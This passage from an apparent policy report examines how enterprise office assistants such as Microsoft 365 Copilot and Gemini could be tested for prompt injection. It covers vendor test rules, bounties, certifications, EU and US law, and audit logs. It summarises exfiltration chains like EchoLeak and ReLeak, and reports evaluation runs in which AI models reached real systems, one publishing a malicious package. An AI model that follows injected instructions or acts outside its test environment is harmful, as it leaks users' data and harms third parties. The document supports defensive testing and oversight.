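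Researchers who study AI audits call this black-box access, because the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that it isn't enough for a rigorous audit. The auditor may miss failures that fuller access would reveal, and often can't explain the ones she finds. Casper and colleagues recommend access to the model's weights and internal computations, documentation, code and the developer's own test results. For an office suite, the documents and code probably matter more than the weights. An auditor who read the code of Copilot's link filter could have found the gap that EchoLeak used, and wouldn't have needed to send any emails to do so.

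The next level is a test tenant with detailed logs and layers that the tester can switch off. Microsoft already provides a small part of this through Defender, which can flag an injection that Copilot encountered in a SharePoint file and name the file. For the rest, the vendor has to record what the assistant retrieved, each layer's decision and which tools the model called. The vendor also has to let the tester run the single-layer tests and scripted tool calls described earlier.

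At the inspection level, a reviewer reads the design, the configuration in force and the vendor's internal test results. This is the best way to find exit channels that nobody thought to test, such as the background file processing in ReLeak. An outsider could also use it to see the success rates that Google must have from its simulated attacks on Gmail and Docs. But a filter can look right in the design and still fail in use, so inspection should guide attack testing and can't replace it.

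| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | That an attack works on the current version | Why other attacks failed, and whether the next layer would have held |
| Test tenant with detailed logs and switchable layers | Which layer stopped each attack, and how well each one works alone | Whether other customers get the same configuration, and any exit channels missing from the test list |
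| Inspection | Which routes exist, where each protection runs, what has changed and what the vendor's own tests found | Whether the protections withstand attacks that nobody has tried |

### What a customer may test in its own tenant

Microsoft has one set of rules for security testing across its online services, including productivity tools and AI services. The same rules apply to customers and to consultancies working for them. Microsoft encourages testers to create trial tenants, check whether their own monitoring detects an attack, and try to break out of "AI system boundaries", for example by getting past restrictions in the system prompt. Testers must own the tenant they use or have explicit permission to test it.

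Most of the test plan in the previous section seems to fit these rules. A tester may presumably send attack emails to her own invented employees, since the ban on phishing covers Microsoft's staff and attacks on other people. She may also ask Copilot to load an image from her own server.

When an attack works, testers must report the vulnerability immediately and may not use it beyond an initial proof of concept. The rules specifically forbid running additional code, extracting secrets or exploring internal networks afterwards. For instance, if code in Copilot's sandbox contacts the tester's server once, the tester should stop there.

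This restriction protects other customers, but it complicates testing of attack chains. EchoLeak had to get past a classifier, a link filter and a content security policy before any data left. A tester who stopped after the first step would have shown only that the classifier missed a malicious email, which Microsoft might not count as a vulnerability. The rules leave unclear whether a whole chain can count as one proof of concept.

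The rules also prohibit automated testing that creates excessive traffic, but set no numerical limit. The earlier plan's 12,000 adaptive attempts over 40 hours average five a minute. That is very little traffic for a service of Copilot's size, but Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt any attack, even one that is part of a valid test.

Microsoft's rules are less clear about whether a customer must ask permission first. In 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring approval for penetration tests of Azure, its cloud platform, but according to the Azure documentation, this change does not apply to its other cloud services. Microsoft's general testing rules do cover those services and mention no approval step. A company planning thousands of attacks on Copilot should get Microsoft's agreement in writing.

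Google is stricter. Its acceptable use policy for Google Cloud, which also covers Workspace, forbids customers from testing the services, or letting anyone else test them, "to find limitations or vulnerabilities, or to evade filtering capabilities", unless their agreement expressly permits it. Google can suspend or terminate the service if they do. Read literally, the policy forbids even asking Gemini to display an image from the customer's own server to find out whether the image filter has a gap.

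Google pays researchers who report flaws in Workspace's AI features, so it clearly accepts some testing. But a customer can't safely assume that this bounty program counts as express permission under its own contract. The customer should ask Google before testing and have the answer added to the contract.

A company testing an outside assistant connected to its mail has to follow the rules of both the assistant's provider and the mail provider. OpenAI invites good-faith security research and runs a bounty program, but it can't authorise anyone to test the Microsoft or Google service that ChatGPT reads from.

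### What the bounties pay for

According to Microsoft's program page, the company ran a bounty specifically for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in an invitation-only live hacking event. Awards went up to $30,000 for some kinds of flaw, but only up to $8,000 for flaws that disclosed information.

The standing bounty programs do not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business assistant. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer assistant, which researchers test with a personal account. Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program*, as revised in October 2026, lists Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive but not Copilot. Microsoft's *Bounty Programs*, the overview page, listed no separate program for Microsoft 365 Copilot in July 2026.

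Microsoft can still pay a researcher under the standard policy in its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, which offers $5,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw and $2,500 for an important one. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* describes how Microsoft widened its bounties to products without a program of their own. A Copilot attack that exposes Outlook mail might also qualify under the M365 program, which pays up to $12,000 for a critical information disclosure, but a researcher can't count on that when deciding whether to start testing.

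These sums are small for the work involved. Aim Security's team spent about three months on Copilot before it found EchoLeak, and $5,000 would not cover one researcher's salary for that long. Security companies can afford such projects because a well-known discovery helps sell their products. If buyers want testers with no products to sell, someone will have to pay those testers more than the standard award.

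Microsoft's bounties exclude prompt injections that affect only the attacker, attacks that reveal the system prompt, and patterns for which Microsoft is already investigating "broad mitigations". The last exclusion could cover many injections, since Microsoft is always working on defenses against injection in general. Payment depends on severity. A 2024 version of Microsoft's severity guide classed data theft or privileged actions as critical if they need no click and important if they do. It classed an injection that only changes the assistant's output as a "content-related issue", which Microsoft's bounties don't pay for.

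By that standard, a falsified summary earns nothing, even if an executive relies on it. This may be why Måløy's attack on Word received no CVE number, although Microsoft hasn't said so.

Google's bounty for AI products excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks as such but pays for their consequences, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It offers up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in its flagship products and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. The flagship products include Workspace's core applications. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* cites one of Google's own examples of a qualifying bug, an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

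Google asks users to report content problems through a feedback button in the product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that these reports include details Google's safety teams need, such as the model version. That is reasonable for an offensive answer, but a false answer caused by a stranger's email is also a security problem. Whether it qualifies for the bounty may depend on whether it also changed the victim's data.

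Bounty totals, like the published disclosures, leave out failed attacks, so they don't show how well a product resists attack. Google counted more than 140 reports on its generative AI products in the program's first year, and about one in six led to a mitigation, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

### Secrecy and safe harbour

A researcher who wants a bounty from Microsoft gives up control over when to publish. She must keep her report confidential until Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and may not include it in a paper under review or a conference submission before then. She must also withhold detailed attack code for 30 days after the fix. The terms set no deadline for Microsoft, and she forfeits the bounty if she sets one herself.

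Secrecy while a vendor fixes a flaw protects customers, as it did with EchoLeak, which stayed open for months. But it also leaves customers relying on a protection that the vendor knows is broken. Måløy published after 144 days, while attacks of the same class still worked. A researcher who did this under the bounty terms might have to return any award.

Microsoft's safe harbour treats research that follows its bounty policy as authorised under US anti-hacking law. Microsoft also promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations, though it alone decides what counts as good faith. The promise doesn't bind third parties.

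Microsoft is less clear that it won't suspend an account. It waives conflicting site policies for permitted research, but under its testing rules, violations can lead to suspension. For a company that runs on Microsoft 365, losing its account could be worse than a lawsuit. This is another reason to use a separate test tenant, preferably with "MSOBB" in the name, as Microsoft requests, so that its staff recognise the attacks as research.

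Proposals for broader protection go back several years. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, wrote that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major foundation model developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

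The bug-bounty company HackerOne (2026) has since published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that organisations can use to authorise such research. CyberScoop reports that the text extends an idea from conventional security, where the US Department of Justice has since 2022 had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith researchers under the main anti-hacking law. The text is also meant for AI safety research and work on unintended outputs. That could help someone studying falsified summaries, since vendors may not class these as security flaws. HackerOne adds that explicit authorisation may help distinguish a test from a data breach under some privacy laws.

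HackerOne can't impose this text on a vendor, so a researcher is protected only if the vendor adopts it. A large customer doesn't have to wait for that, because it can negotiate equivalent terms for its own tests:

- Express permission to test named products for prompt injection, including through a consultancy.
- A promise not to suspend the customer's working tenant because of attacks in the test tenant.
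- An agreed limit on automated traffic, and a contact who can confirm that a test is legitimate.
- Permission to complete a chain of bypasses with canary data, with a clear point at which to stop.
- A date after which the customer may publish, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

### Comparing the candidates

Independent researchers and academics have the fewest ties to the vendors. Their work on office assistants includes Måløy's Word attack and the calendar attacks by Nassi, Cohen and Yair. They can spend months on a problem that interests them and don't have to test anything else, so their findings provide little evidence about the parts of a suite they never tried.

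Security companies have had the most success attacking complete products. EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ChatMate, GeminiJack and ReLeak were all found by such companies, which sell defences. They rarely publish failed attacks, because showing that a product resisted attack does little to help them sell their own protection.

Teams paid by the vendor usually get better access, but the vendor decides what they examine. Casaba's assessment of Copilot and Trajectory Labs' test of Auto Mode are examples. Even if the testers are honest, the vendor can have them measure the wrong thing, and it can choose not to publish a bad result.

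Government institutes have no product to sell and can sometimes get access that other outsiders can't. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked with red-teamers from its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), on prompt-injection attacks against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025 it reported that new attacks had raised the success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 11% to 81%. Later that year OpenAI credited CAISI with finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product, that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. Neither institute appears to have published a test of Copilot or Gemini inside an office suite. Governments set both institutes' priorities, and much of their access depends on companies.

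Accounting and certification firms know how to check that a control exists and has operated all year, a skill most testers who write attacks lack. We know of no published injection test of an office suite by such a firm. To do this testing, the firms would need to hire or subcontract people who can write attacks.

Antivirus laboratories offer a useful model because they run the same threats against competing products over the same period and publish the results side by side. Laboratories such as AV-Comparatives and SE Labs don't appear to have done this for prompt injection in office suites. It would be harder than testing antivirus programs because each suite needs its own tenant, permissions and fictional company, and the vendor can change the product during the test. Some laboratories also charge vendors for taking part, which gives them a conflict of interest too.

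Large customers have the most direct interest in the results, and they can test with their own settings. Few have staff who can carry out an adaptive attack, but they can hire people who can. They also have bargaining power, especially when they buy together.

Joint buyers can get a vendor to make changes, as the Dutch public sector has shown. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, published a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot and advised its members not to use the product yet. The high risks it identified concerned privacy, including incomplete information about the data Microsoft collects and inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers. Microsoft made changes, and SURF lowered its rating of the risks in 2025.

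An assessment of this kind examines how a product handles personal data, not whether a stranger's email can make the assistant leak it, so SURF's result isn't evidence about prompt injection. But a group of buyers did get a very large vendor to answer detailed questions and change its product. The same group could make an adaptive test, with protection layers that testers can turn on and off, a condition of its next contract.

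| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Usual access | Freedom to publish | Known injection tests of office assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunters and academics | High, but coverage is patchy | High | Ordinary account | Restricted until a fix if they want a bounty | Several |
| Security firms that sell defences | High | No tie to the vendor, but products to sell | Ordinary account | Same as above | Most of the Copilot cases |
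| Teams paid by the vendor | High | Limited | Whatever the vendor grants | Usually needs the vendor's consent | Casaba's assessment |
| Government institutes | High | No products to sell | Sometimes special access | Depends on agreements with developers | ChatGPT Agent, but no suite found |
| Accounting and certification firms | Strong on controls, unproven on attacks | Paid by the audited company | Inspection | Usually limited | None found |
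| Antivirus-style laboratories | Strong on comparisons, unproven on injection | Vendors may pay fees | Ordinary account | High | None found |
| Large customers and public purchasers | Varies, can hire experts | High, though they depend on the suite | Own tenant and its logs | Depends on the contract | None found |

No candidate has everything a good test needs. The most promising arrangement is probably for a group of purchasers to hire experienced attackers and use its bargaining power to get them a proper test tenant. An auditor could then check whether customers receive the same configuration the attackers tested.

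### Ratings that look like comparisons

Buyers may find a comparison of Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace by the security company PromptArmor. Its public page advertises a report on 26 kinds of risk but shows no injection results. The page lists Google AI Studio and Microsoft's Power Apps as AI features, but these are tools for building with AI, not the assistants that read employees' mail.

Adversa AI's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Security Risks* is more detailed. It gives Copilot 4.56 for overall risk and 5 out of 15 for its defences, citing published attacks and Microsoft's documentation. It is a useful guide to earlier research, including Rehberger's manipulation of Copilot's memory. But Adversa describes no attacks of its own, so its scores summarise what others found and chose to publish.

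At least one of Adversa's scores looks wrong. Adversa rates the danger from code execution at 1 out of 4 on the grounds that Copilot's default configuration exposes no code sandbox, but Rubrik and Cato both broke out of the sandbox in which Copilot runs Python. The latest flaw Adversa cites is from May 2026, before either team published, and a desk review can easily miss a feature that nobody has yet attacked in public.

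### When the test environment fails

In 2026, some testers' mistakes affected real companies. Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models for their developers, ran cybersecurity exercises in which models were supposed to attack invented targets. According to a column in SC Media, an environment used to test an OpenAI model was supposed to be isolated but had internet access. One invented target's name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site.

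Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. In one, a model solved an exercise by publishing a malicious package in a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying problem in one evaluation scenario, fixed it, and notified those affected.

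These exercises tested how well models can attack, but a test of an office suite could go wrong in a similar way. If an invented supplier's domain belongs to a real company, a hijacked assistant might send that company phishing emails. A tester should own every domain and mailbox in the scenario and block messages to all others.

A faulty environment can also make a product look safer than it is. If the server that catches canary data is offline for a day, every leak that day will look like a failed attack. To detect this, the tester can send a known canary to the server at the start and end of each session.

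The SC Media column proposes contract terms for problems found months after a test. The tester would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the targets, and the model and safeguards in use. The tester would have to tell the client about any serious defect it later finds in an environment used for the client's runs, even if it finds the defect during another customer's test. The client could also ask the tester to check the client's past runs against the faulty configuration and report which were affected.

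This is a sensible proposal, and it takes little work if the tester starts keeping the records before the first run. Reconstructing them afterwards is a lot of work, when logs have expired and nobody knows which runs used which settings. It is unclear from the column, which is an opinion piece, whether anyone has signed such a contract.

An office suite's vendor should accept the same duty, because its servers are part of the test environment. Suppose Microsoft discovers that its classifier ran with the wrong settings in some tenants during March. A client whose test ran in March needs to know whether its tenant was affected. Otherwise it may rely on results for a configuration that no other customer had.

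### Who pays, and who may publish

A vendor that pays for a test can choose a tester it expects to be lenient, and a tester who wants the next contract has a reason to please the vendor. Disclosing the payment helps readers judge the result but doesn't remove that incentive. Pooled funding weakens it, because the tester works for many buyers and no single company can end the arrangement.

The cost per buyer would be modest. The smaller test plan in the previous section took 255 hours of human work, which comes to about $64,000 for one suite at an illustrative $250 an hour. Testing two suites four times a year would cost roughly $510,000, or $5,100 a year for each of 100 customers. Adaptive attacks and the test tenants would add to this, but repeat rounds should cost less than the first. Vendors could also pay into the pool, provided they had no say in choosing the tester or the attacks.

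Members of a funding pool have already bought one of the suites and may not welcome news that they chose badly. Companies that don't pay would also benefit from a published report, so some will wait for others to fund it. Public purchasers are well placed to start a pool because they already buy together and have a duty to people beyond their own staff.

The tester and vendor should agree on the right to publish before anyone knows the result. The vendor needs time, perhaps 90 days, to fix flaws and correct factual errors in the report, but it shouldn't be able to veto the report or hold it back by never declaring a flaw fixed. If a flaw is still open when the period ends, the tester can publish the result and name the layer that failed, leaving out the details an attacker would need. The contract should also require publication when the product does well.

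Replacing the tester every few years limits how close it can get to the vendor and brings in people with different attack ideas. But rotation also loses experience, such as what the team that found EchoLeak and later ReLeak had built up. A pool could keep most of that experience by overlapping two teams for a year. The outgoing team would hand over its secret attacks and the records of its test runs, and the new team would repeat the old attacks before trying its own.

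## Do existing certificates, audits and laws cover prompt injection?

SOC 2 and two ISO standards, the certificates that buyers of an office suite see most often, do not require anyone to attack the suite's assistant with a malicious email. Some newer AI schemes require adversarial tests, but none clearly requires a search for a chain of gaps like EchoLeak. EU law gives banks and insurers strong rights to inspect and test their suppliers, and gives other customers weaker rights.

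### What the auditor does

An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor chooses which services to include and describes its controls. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether those controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether they operated over a period, often six to twelve months.

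An auditor checks controls mainly by interviewing staff, reading configurations and taking samples. If Microsoft had listed Copilot's link filter as a control before EchoLeak, the auditor could have read the design, confirmed that the filter was switched on, and checked that a sample of changes to it had been tested and approved. The filter would probably have passed despite its gap, because it existed and ran.

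Many vendors also list a regular penetration test, in which hired testers attack the service. The vendor decides whether those attacks include sending malicious emails to the assistant. The SOC 2 auditor checks that the test took place and that the vendor dealt with the findings, but doesn't normally repeat the test.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. The vendor defines the scope, assesses its own risks and states which of the standard's 93 listed controls it applies. A certification body audits this management system, returns each year for a smaller audit, and repeats the full audit every three years. The listed controls include change management and security testing during development, but none is specific to prompt injection.

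ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The vendor has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems and decide how to verify that they work as intended. An auditor may well ask how the vendor tests for prompt injection, but the standard doesn't specify which attacks to test, how often to test, or what success rate is acceptable.

Customers can usually read a SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement. Some vendors also publish a SOC 3 report, a shorter version that omits the details of the auditor's tests. An ISO certificate shows little more than the scope and the dates, and the vendor decides who may read the audit report behind it.

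In 2025 Microsoft announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Google lists SOC 2 and both ISO standards for Gemini in Workspace. Buyers should still compare the current scope statement with the features their company uses, because vendors add features between audits. The name "Copilot" on a certificate doesn't show whether the auditor examined file creation or the code sandbox, both of which leaked data in ReLeak.

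### Schemes that require attacks

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to requiring the right test. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the requirements. Vendors must have a programme that tests resilience against "adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts" at least quarterly. Outside experts must also test the agent's tool calls every three months. Another requirement, on unsafe output, lists blocking unsafe URLs as an example, which is the layer where EchoLeak's data got out.

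AIUC-1 requires a company to document which changes to its system need formal approval, including a change of model, and to test those changes internally before deployment. Outside testers might not test the new model until the next quarterly round, which can be too late. Måløy reports that a modified version of his Word attack worked a day after Microsoft changed Copilot's model.

A tester who sent malicious emails every quarter would have had a fair chance of getting past Copilot's classifier, but finding the rest of the attack chain would have depended on the tester's skill and time. AIUC-1's published controls don't set an attack budget or require testers to adapt their attacks to the defence.

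*AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, describes the AIUC-1 scheme as including independent assurance. Accredited outside auditors assess the vendor's controls, but AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, and it acknowledges a commercial interest in third-party assurance.

AIUC-1 does not make the results public. Vendors must restrict access to their test records and, under a separate requirement, limit what they disclose about their systems, including performance metrics. Keeping working attacks secret is sensible, but a vendor could cite the second requirement as a reason not to publish the success rates a buyer needs.

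The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public registry called STAR, where cloud providers declare which security controls they have. STAR's AI version uses a catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix, which grew to 247 control objectives in June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). At Level 1, the vendor answers a questionnaire without a third-party audit, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. The vendor can add a badge by having software validate the answers.

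Level 2 adds an ISO certificate. This originally had to be ISO/IEC 42001, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, but vendors can now extend an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate instead. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* quotes the matrix's requirement for independent assessments "according to relevant standards at least annually", which an assessor can meet without attempting any attacks.

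The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first organisations to reach Level 2, in November 2025. Varonis published SearchLeak seven months later, and Cato published ReLeak about a year later. These findings show that Level 2 gives a buyer little evidence about whether an attacker can get data out. The assessors did not necessarily make a mistake, because an ISO certificate and a questionnaire are not designed to find attack chains like these.

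HITRUST, a US organisation whose certificates are common in health care, has drafted requirements for AI security. One would require assessments such as AI red teaming "at least annually". Its examples of threats are poisoning and model inversion, a way of reconstructing training data from a model's answers. A vendor could therefore meet the requirement without testing its product against malicious emails.

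Another draft HITRUST requirement fits indirect injection better, as it would have organisations filter all inputs for suspicious patterns, including attachments and data from other systems. But Copilot already had such a filter, and Aim Labs got past it.

OWASP takes a more technical approach with its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of 191 testable requirements for auditors and buyers, now in its first stable version. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels, and OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. Since AISVS is not a certificate, the buyer and vendor have to agree on who does the testing and who may read the results.

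Whether anyone tries an adaptive attack can depend on the level. A March 2026 draft of the chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* requires developers at every level to run a set of red-team prompts and jailbreak probes on each model update, but only Level 3 calls for "attacks specifically designed to defeat the deployed defenses". If version 1.0 keeps this division, an office suite can meet OWASP's recommended minimum after passing only static tests.

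AISVS also covers outside assistants connected to a company's mail. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* describes a requirement to screen responses from connected tools for indirect injection before they reach the model. The requirement applies to the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect assistants such as Claude to other programs. Beard works for LRQA, which sells AI testing, but his main point, that governance documents don't prove that controls work, is sound.

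### Government catalogues

The US standards agency NIST plans to adapt its general security catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) proposes several overlays, including one for assistants built on language models and two for agents. By October 2026, NIST had released an outline for comment only for the predictive AI overlay. An auditor therefore has no finished overlay to apply to Copilot or Gemini. When one exists, it will be guidance and not a certificate, so somebody else would have to require the tests.

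NIST has also published a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. NIST sees this as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updates. The proof doesn't show how much work an attack on a particular product would take. A certificate based on one round of testing may still be useful, but its value declines as attackers learn.

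ETSI, a European standards body, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. In its voluntary baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, ETSI tells developers to test systems for security before release and again after major updates. It recommends independent testers and asks developers to share the findings with the organisations that operate the system. Microsoft both develops and operates Copilot, so it could follow that advice without showing customers the findings. ETSI sets no regular testing interval and doesn't require a search for attack chains.

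FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. Under its established rules, an outside assessor examines each service every year, including with a penetration test. Agencies can read the results, but the public can't. In 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising AI assistants, which shortens the wait for approval but adds no test for prompt injection. FedRAMP's controls come from SP 800-53, whose general catalogue doesn't mention prompt injection either. The test plan therefore determines whether an assessor sends the assistant malicious mail.

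### What the law requires

The EU AI Act places its main security duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or assessing credit. Providers must make these systems resilient to attempts by outsiders to exploit vulnerabilities and alter the systems' use or outputs. That wording fits prompt injection well. But an assistant that summarises email is not normally high-risk, and for most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. A 2026 amendment also postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

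An employer that uses an assistant to rank job applicants, for example, can change the assistant's legal status. The employer may then take on a provider's duties for the product, even though it can't inspect or switch off the product's protection layers.

The Act also requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". That duty covers the developer of the model inside an office suite, but it concerns large-scale risks from the model, so the testing wouldn't uncover a faulty link filter. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

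The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold as a product, such as an installed copy of Outlook, along with the remote processing it needs to work. The Act largely excludes services that customers use only through a browser. The same flaw in Copilot might therefore fall under the Act for an employee who uses the installed version of Outlook, but not for one who uses Outlook in a browser.

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to test their products regularly and may not sell them with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most will assess their own products. The ban would not have prevented the release of the product affected by EchoLeak, because nobody outside Aim Labs knew of the flaws before the team reported them. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This rule would not have required Microsoft to report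 EchoLeak, because the company found no exploitation of it.

Financial companies in the EU have much stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, its contract must let the company, the company's appointed auditor and the regulator inspect and audit the service. Some larger institutions must also run threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, in which hired testers imitate real attackers on live systems. Suppliers in scope must cooperate, and institutions that share a supplier can test it jointly.

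A bank could use these rights to have its office assistant attacked in a test, but only if it decides that the assistant supports a critical function. Its mail system probably does, but the bank could more easily decide that an assistant that summarises the mail does not. If one customer's audit would affect other customers, the supplier can also propose other forms of assurance, which often include certificates. Under DORA's detailed rules, however, financial companies must not rely on certificates alone over time.

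Other EU customers can use the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires a vendor that processes personal data for a company to allow and contribute to audits. Both sides must also regularly test their security measures. But the regulation doesn't specify which attacks to test for, and large cloud vendors usually answer audit requests with the same SOC 2 and ISO reports.

Recent US state legislation does not fill the gap. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. This could help buyers find a competent auditor, but it would not require vendors to hire one. California's SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to verify AI developers that volunteered. Illinois's SB 315 concerns developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

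Laws on frontier models usually address much larger harms than a stolen mailbox. California's SB 53, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A prompt injection in an office suite could conceivably contribute to such an event, but laws with this aim would not make a vendor test for ordinary email theft.

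### What each would have required

The table applies the same two questions to every scheme and law. "Chain" means a route like EchoLeak's.

| Scheme or law | Search for a chain before release? | Retest after a model change? | Who tests or assesses, and who can read the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | No | Only if the vendor's own process requires it | Accounting firm; customers, in confidence |
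| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | No, the vendor chooses its tests | Only if the vendor's own process requires it | Certification body; certificate shows scope and dates |
| AIUC-1 | Partly: tests for injection, but not specifically for chains | Yes, internally for changes that need approval; outside tests are quarterly | Outside auditors and AIUC; not public |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | No | Not specifically, assessments are annual | Certification body; questionnaire is public |
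| HITRUST draft | Partly: red teaming is one option, but injection is not a named threat | At least annual tests | The organisation arranges its own tests |
| OWASP AISVS, March 2026 draft | Adaptive attacks at Level 3 only | Yes, a fixed test suite at every level | Depends on the contract |
| NIST overlays | Not yet | Not yet | No assessment exists yet |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security tests, but not specifically for chains | Yes, after major updates | Independent testers recommended; findings go to system operators |
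| FedRAMP | Only if the test plan includes it | Depends on how the programme classifies the change | Outside assessor; agencies |
| EU AI Act | No, for an ordinary office assistant | No, for an ordinary office assistant | Mostly the provider, for high-risk systems |
| Cyber Resilience Act | General security tests from December 2027, for products it covers | Regular tests, without a specific rule for models | Mostly the manufacturer |
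| DORA | No, but financial customers can test after release | Only if the customer arranges it | Customer, its appointed auditor or regulator; not public |
| SB 813, AB 1405 and SB 315 | No duty aimed at office products | No duty aimed at office products | Not applicable |

Retesting appears more often in the table than a search for chains. It is easier to write into a standard, since an auditor can compare the date of a model change with the date of a test. Few auditors are trained to judge whether a tester looked hard enough for a chain.

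### What certificates establish, and what they leave unproved

Certification audits can find failures that attack testers rarely see. A tester in one tenant can't tell whether a former employee of the vendor still has administrator access, or whether engineers changed a filter without approval. An auditor who samples a year of records can find such problems. The auditor can also check whether someone at the vendor is responsible for approving new models, and whether the vendor has a working procedure for handling reports from outside researchers.

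A shared standard is also easier to put in a contract. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) argues that STAR is one of the few frameworks with enough institutional weight for buyers, auditors and regulators to take it seriously. A small company can't negotiate its own audit of Microsoft, but it can refuse to buy from a vendor without a recognised certificate. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to check that customers put audit requirements in their vendor contracts. If those requirements include a certificate, the customer could treat its lapse as a breach.

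This justifies requiring certificates, but it is weak evidence that an assistant resists injection. Auditors usually examine controls one at a time, so they can miss an attack that gets through all of them. Each layer that Aim Labs bypassed in EchoLeak could have passed an audit on its own.

A certificate also can't show that the customer has configured the product safely. For an office suite, that configuration includes file permissions and any protections that are off by default. In proposed guidance for banks, AIUC writes that provider certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. It adds that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create false confidence across many companies at once. These warnings are more credible because AIUC would gain from wider use of certificates.

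A buyer who receives a certificate should ask for the report of any attack tests behind it and a list of what the vendor has changed since then. The certificate alone is evidence of how the vendor manages security, but not of how often a malicious email succeeds.

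## What do the products' logs show customers today?

When a company suspects that a stranger's text has hijacked its assistant, the investigator has five questions:

- Which text carried the instruction?
- What did the assistant read because of it?
- What did the assistant do?
- What left the organisation?
- Which protection noticed, if any did?

Customers can usually answer the second question from the Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log. They can answer the first, third and fifth only in part, and the fourth hardly at all.

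Microsoft (2026) introduced a playbook for such investigations in June 2026. Investigators first establish who used Copilot, when and in which service. They then check what Copilot accessed, and finally look at warnings, such as a detected injection. This order makes sense because a warning is hard to interpret without knowing what Copilot was reading at the time.

### The Copilot record, field by field

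Whenever an employee uses Copilot, Microsoft adds a CopilotInteraction record to her company's audit log. Customers who have auditing switched on don't need to configure anything else. The record includes the user, the time and the fields in this table, which Microsoft documented as of February 2026.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| AppIdentity and AppHost | The Copilot product, and the program in which the employee used it, such as Word or Outlook |
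| Contexts | The file, chat or meeting she was in |
| Messages | An identifier for each prompt and answer, and a JailbreakDetected flag for prompts |
| AccessedResources | The files, emails and other items Copilot accessed, with name, address, sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or modified each one |
| XPIADetected, for each accessed item | Whether Microsoft detected an indirect injection in that item |
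| PolicyDetails and Status, for each accessed item | Whether a policy blocked or restricted access, and whether Copilot's action succeeded |
| AISystemPlugin | The plugins in use, including "BingWebSearch" if Copilot searched the web |
| AgentId, AgentName and AgentVersion | The custom agent involved, if there was one |
| ModelTransparencyDetails | The model's name, version and provider |

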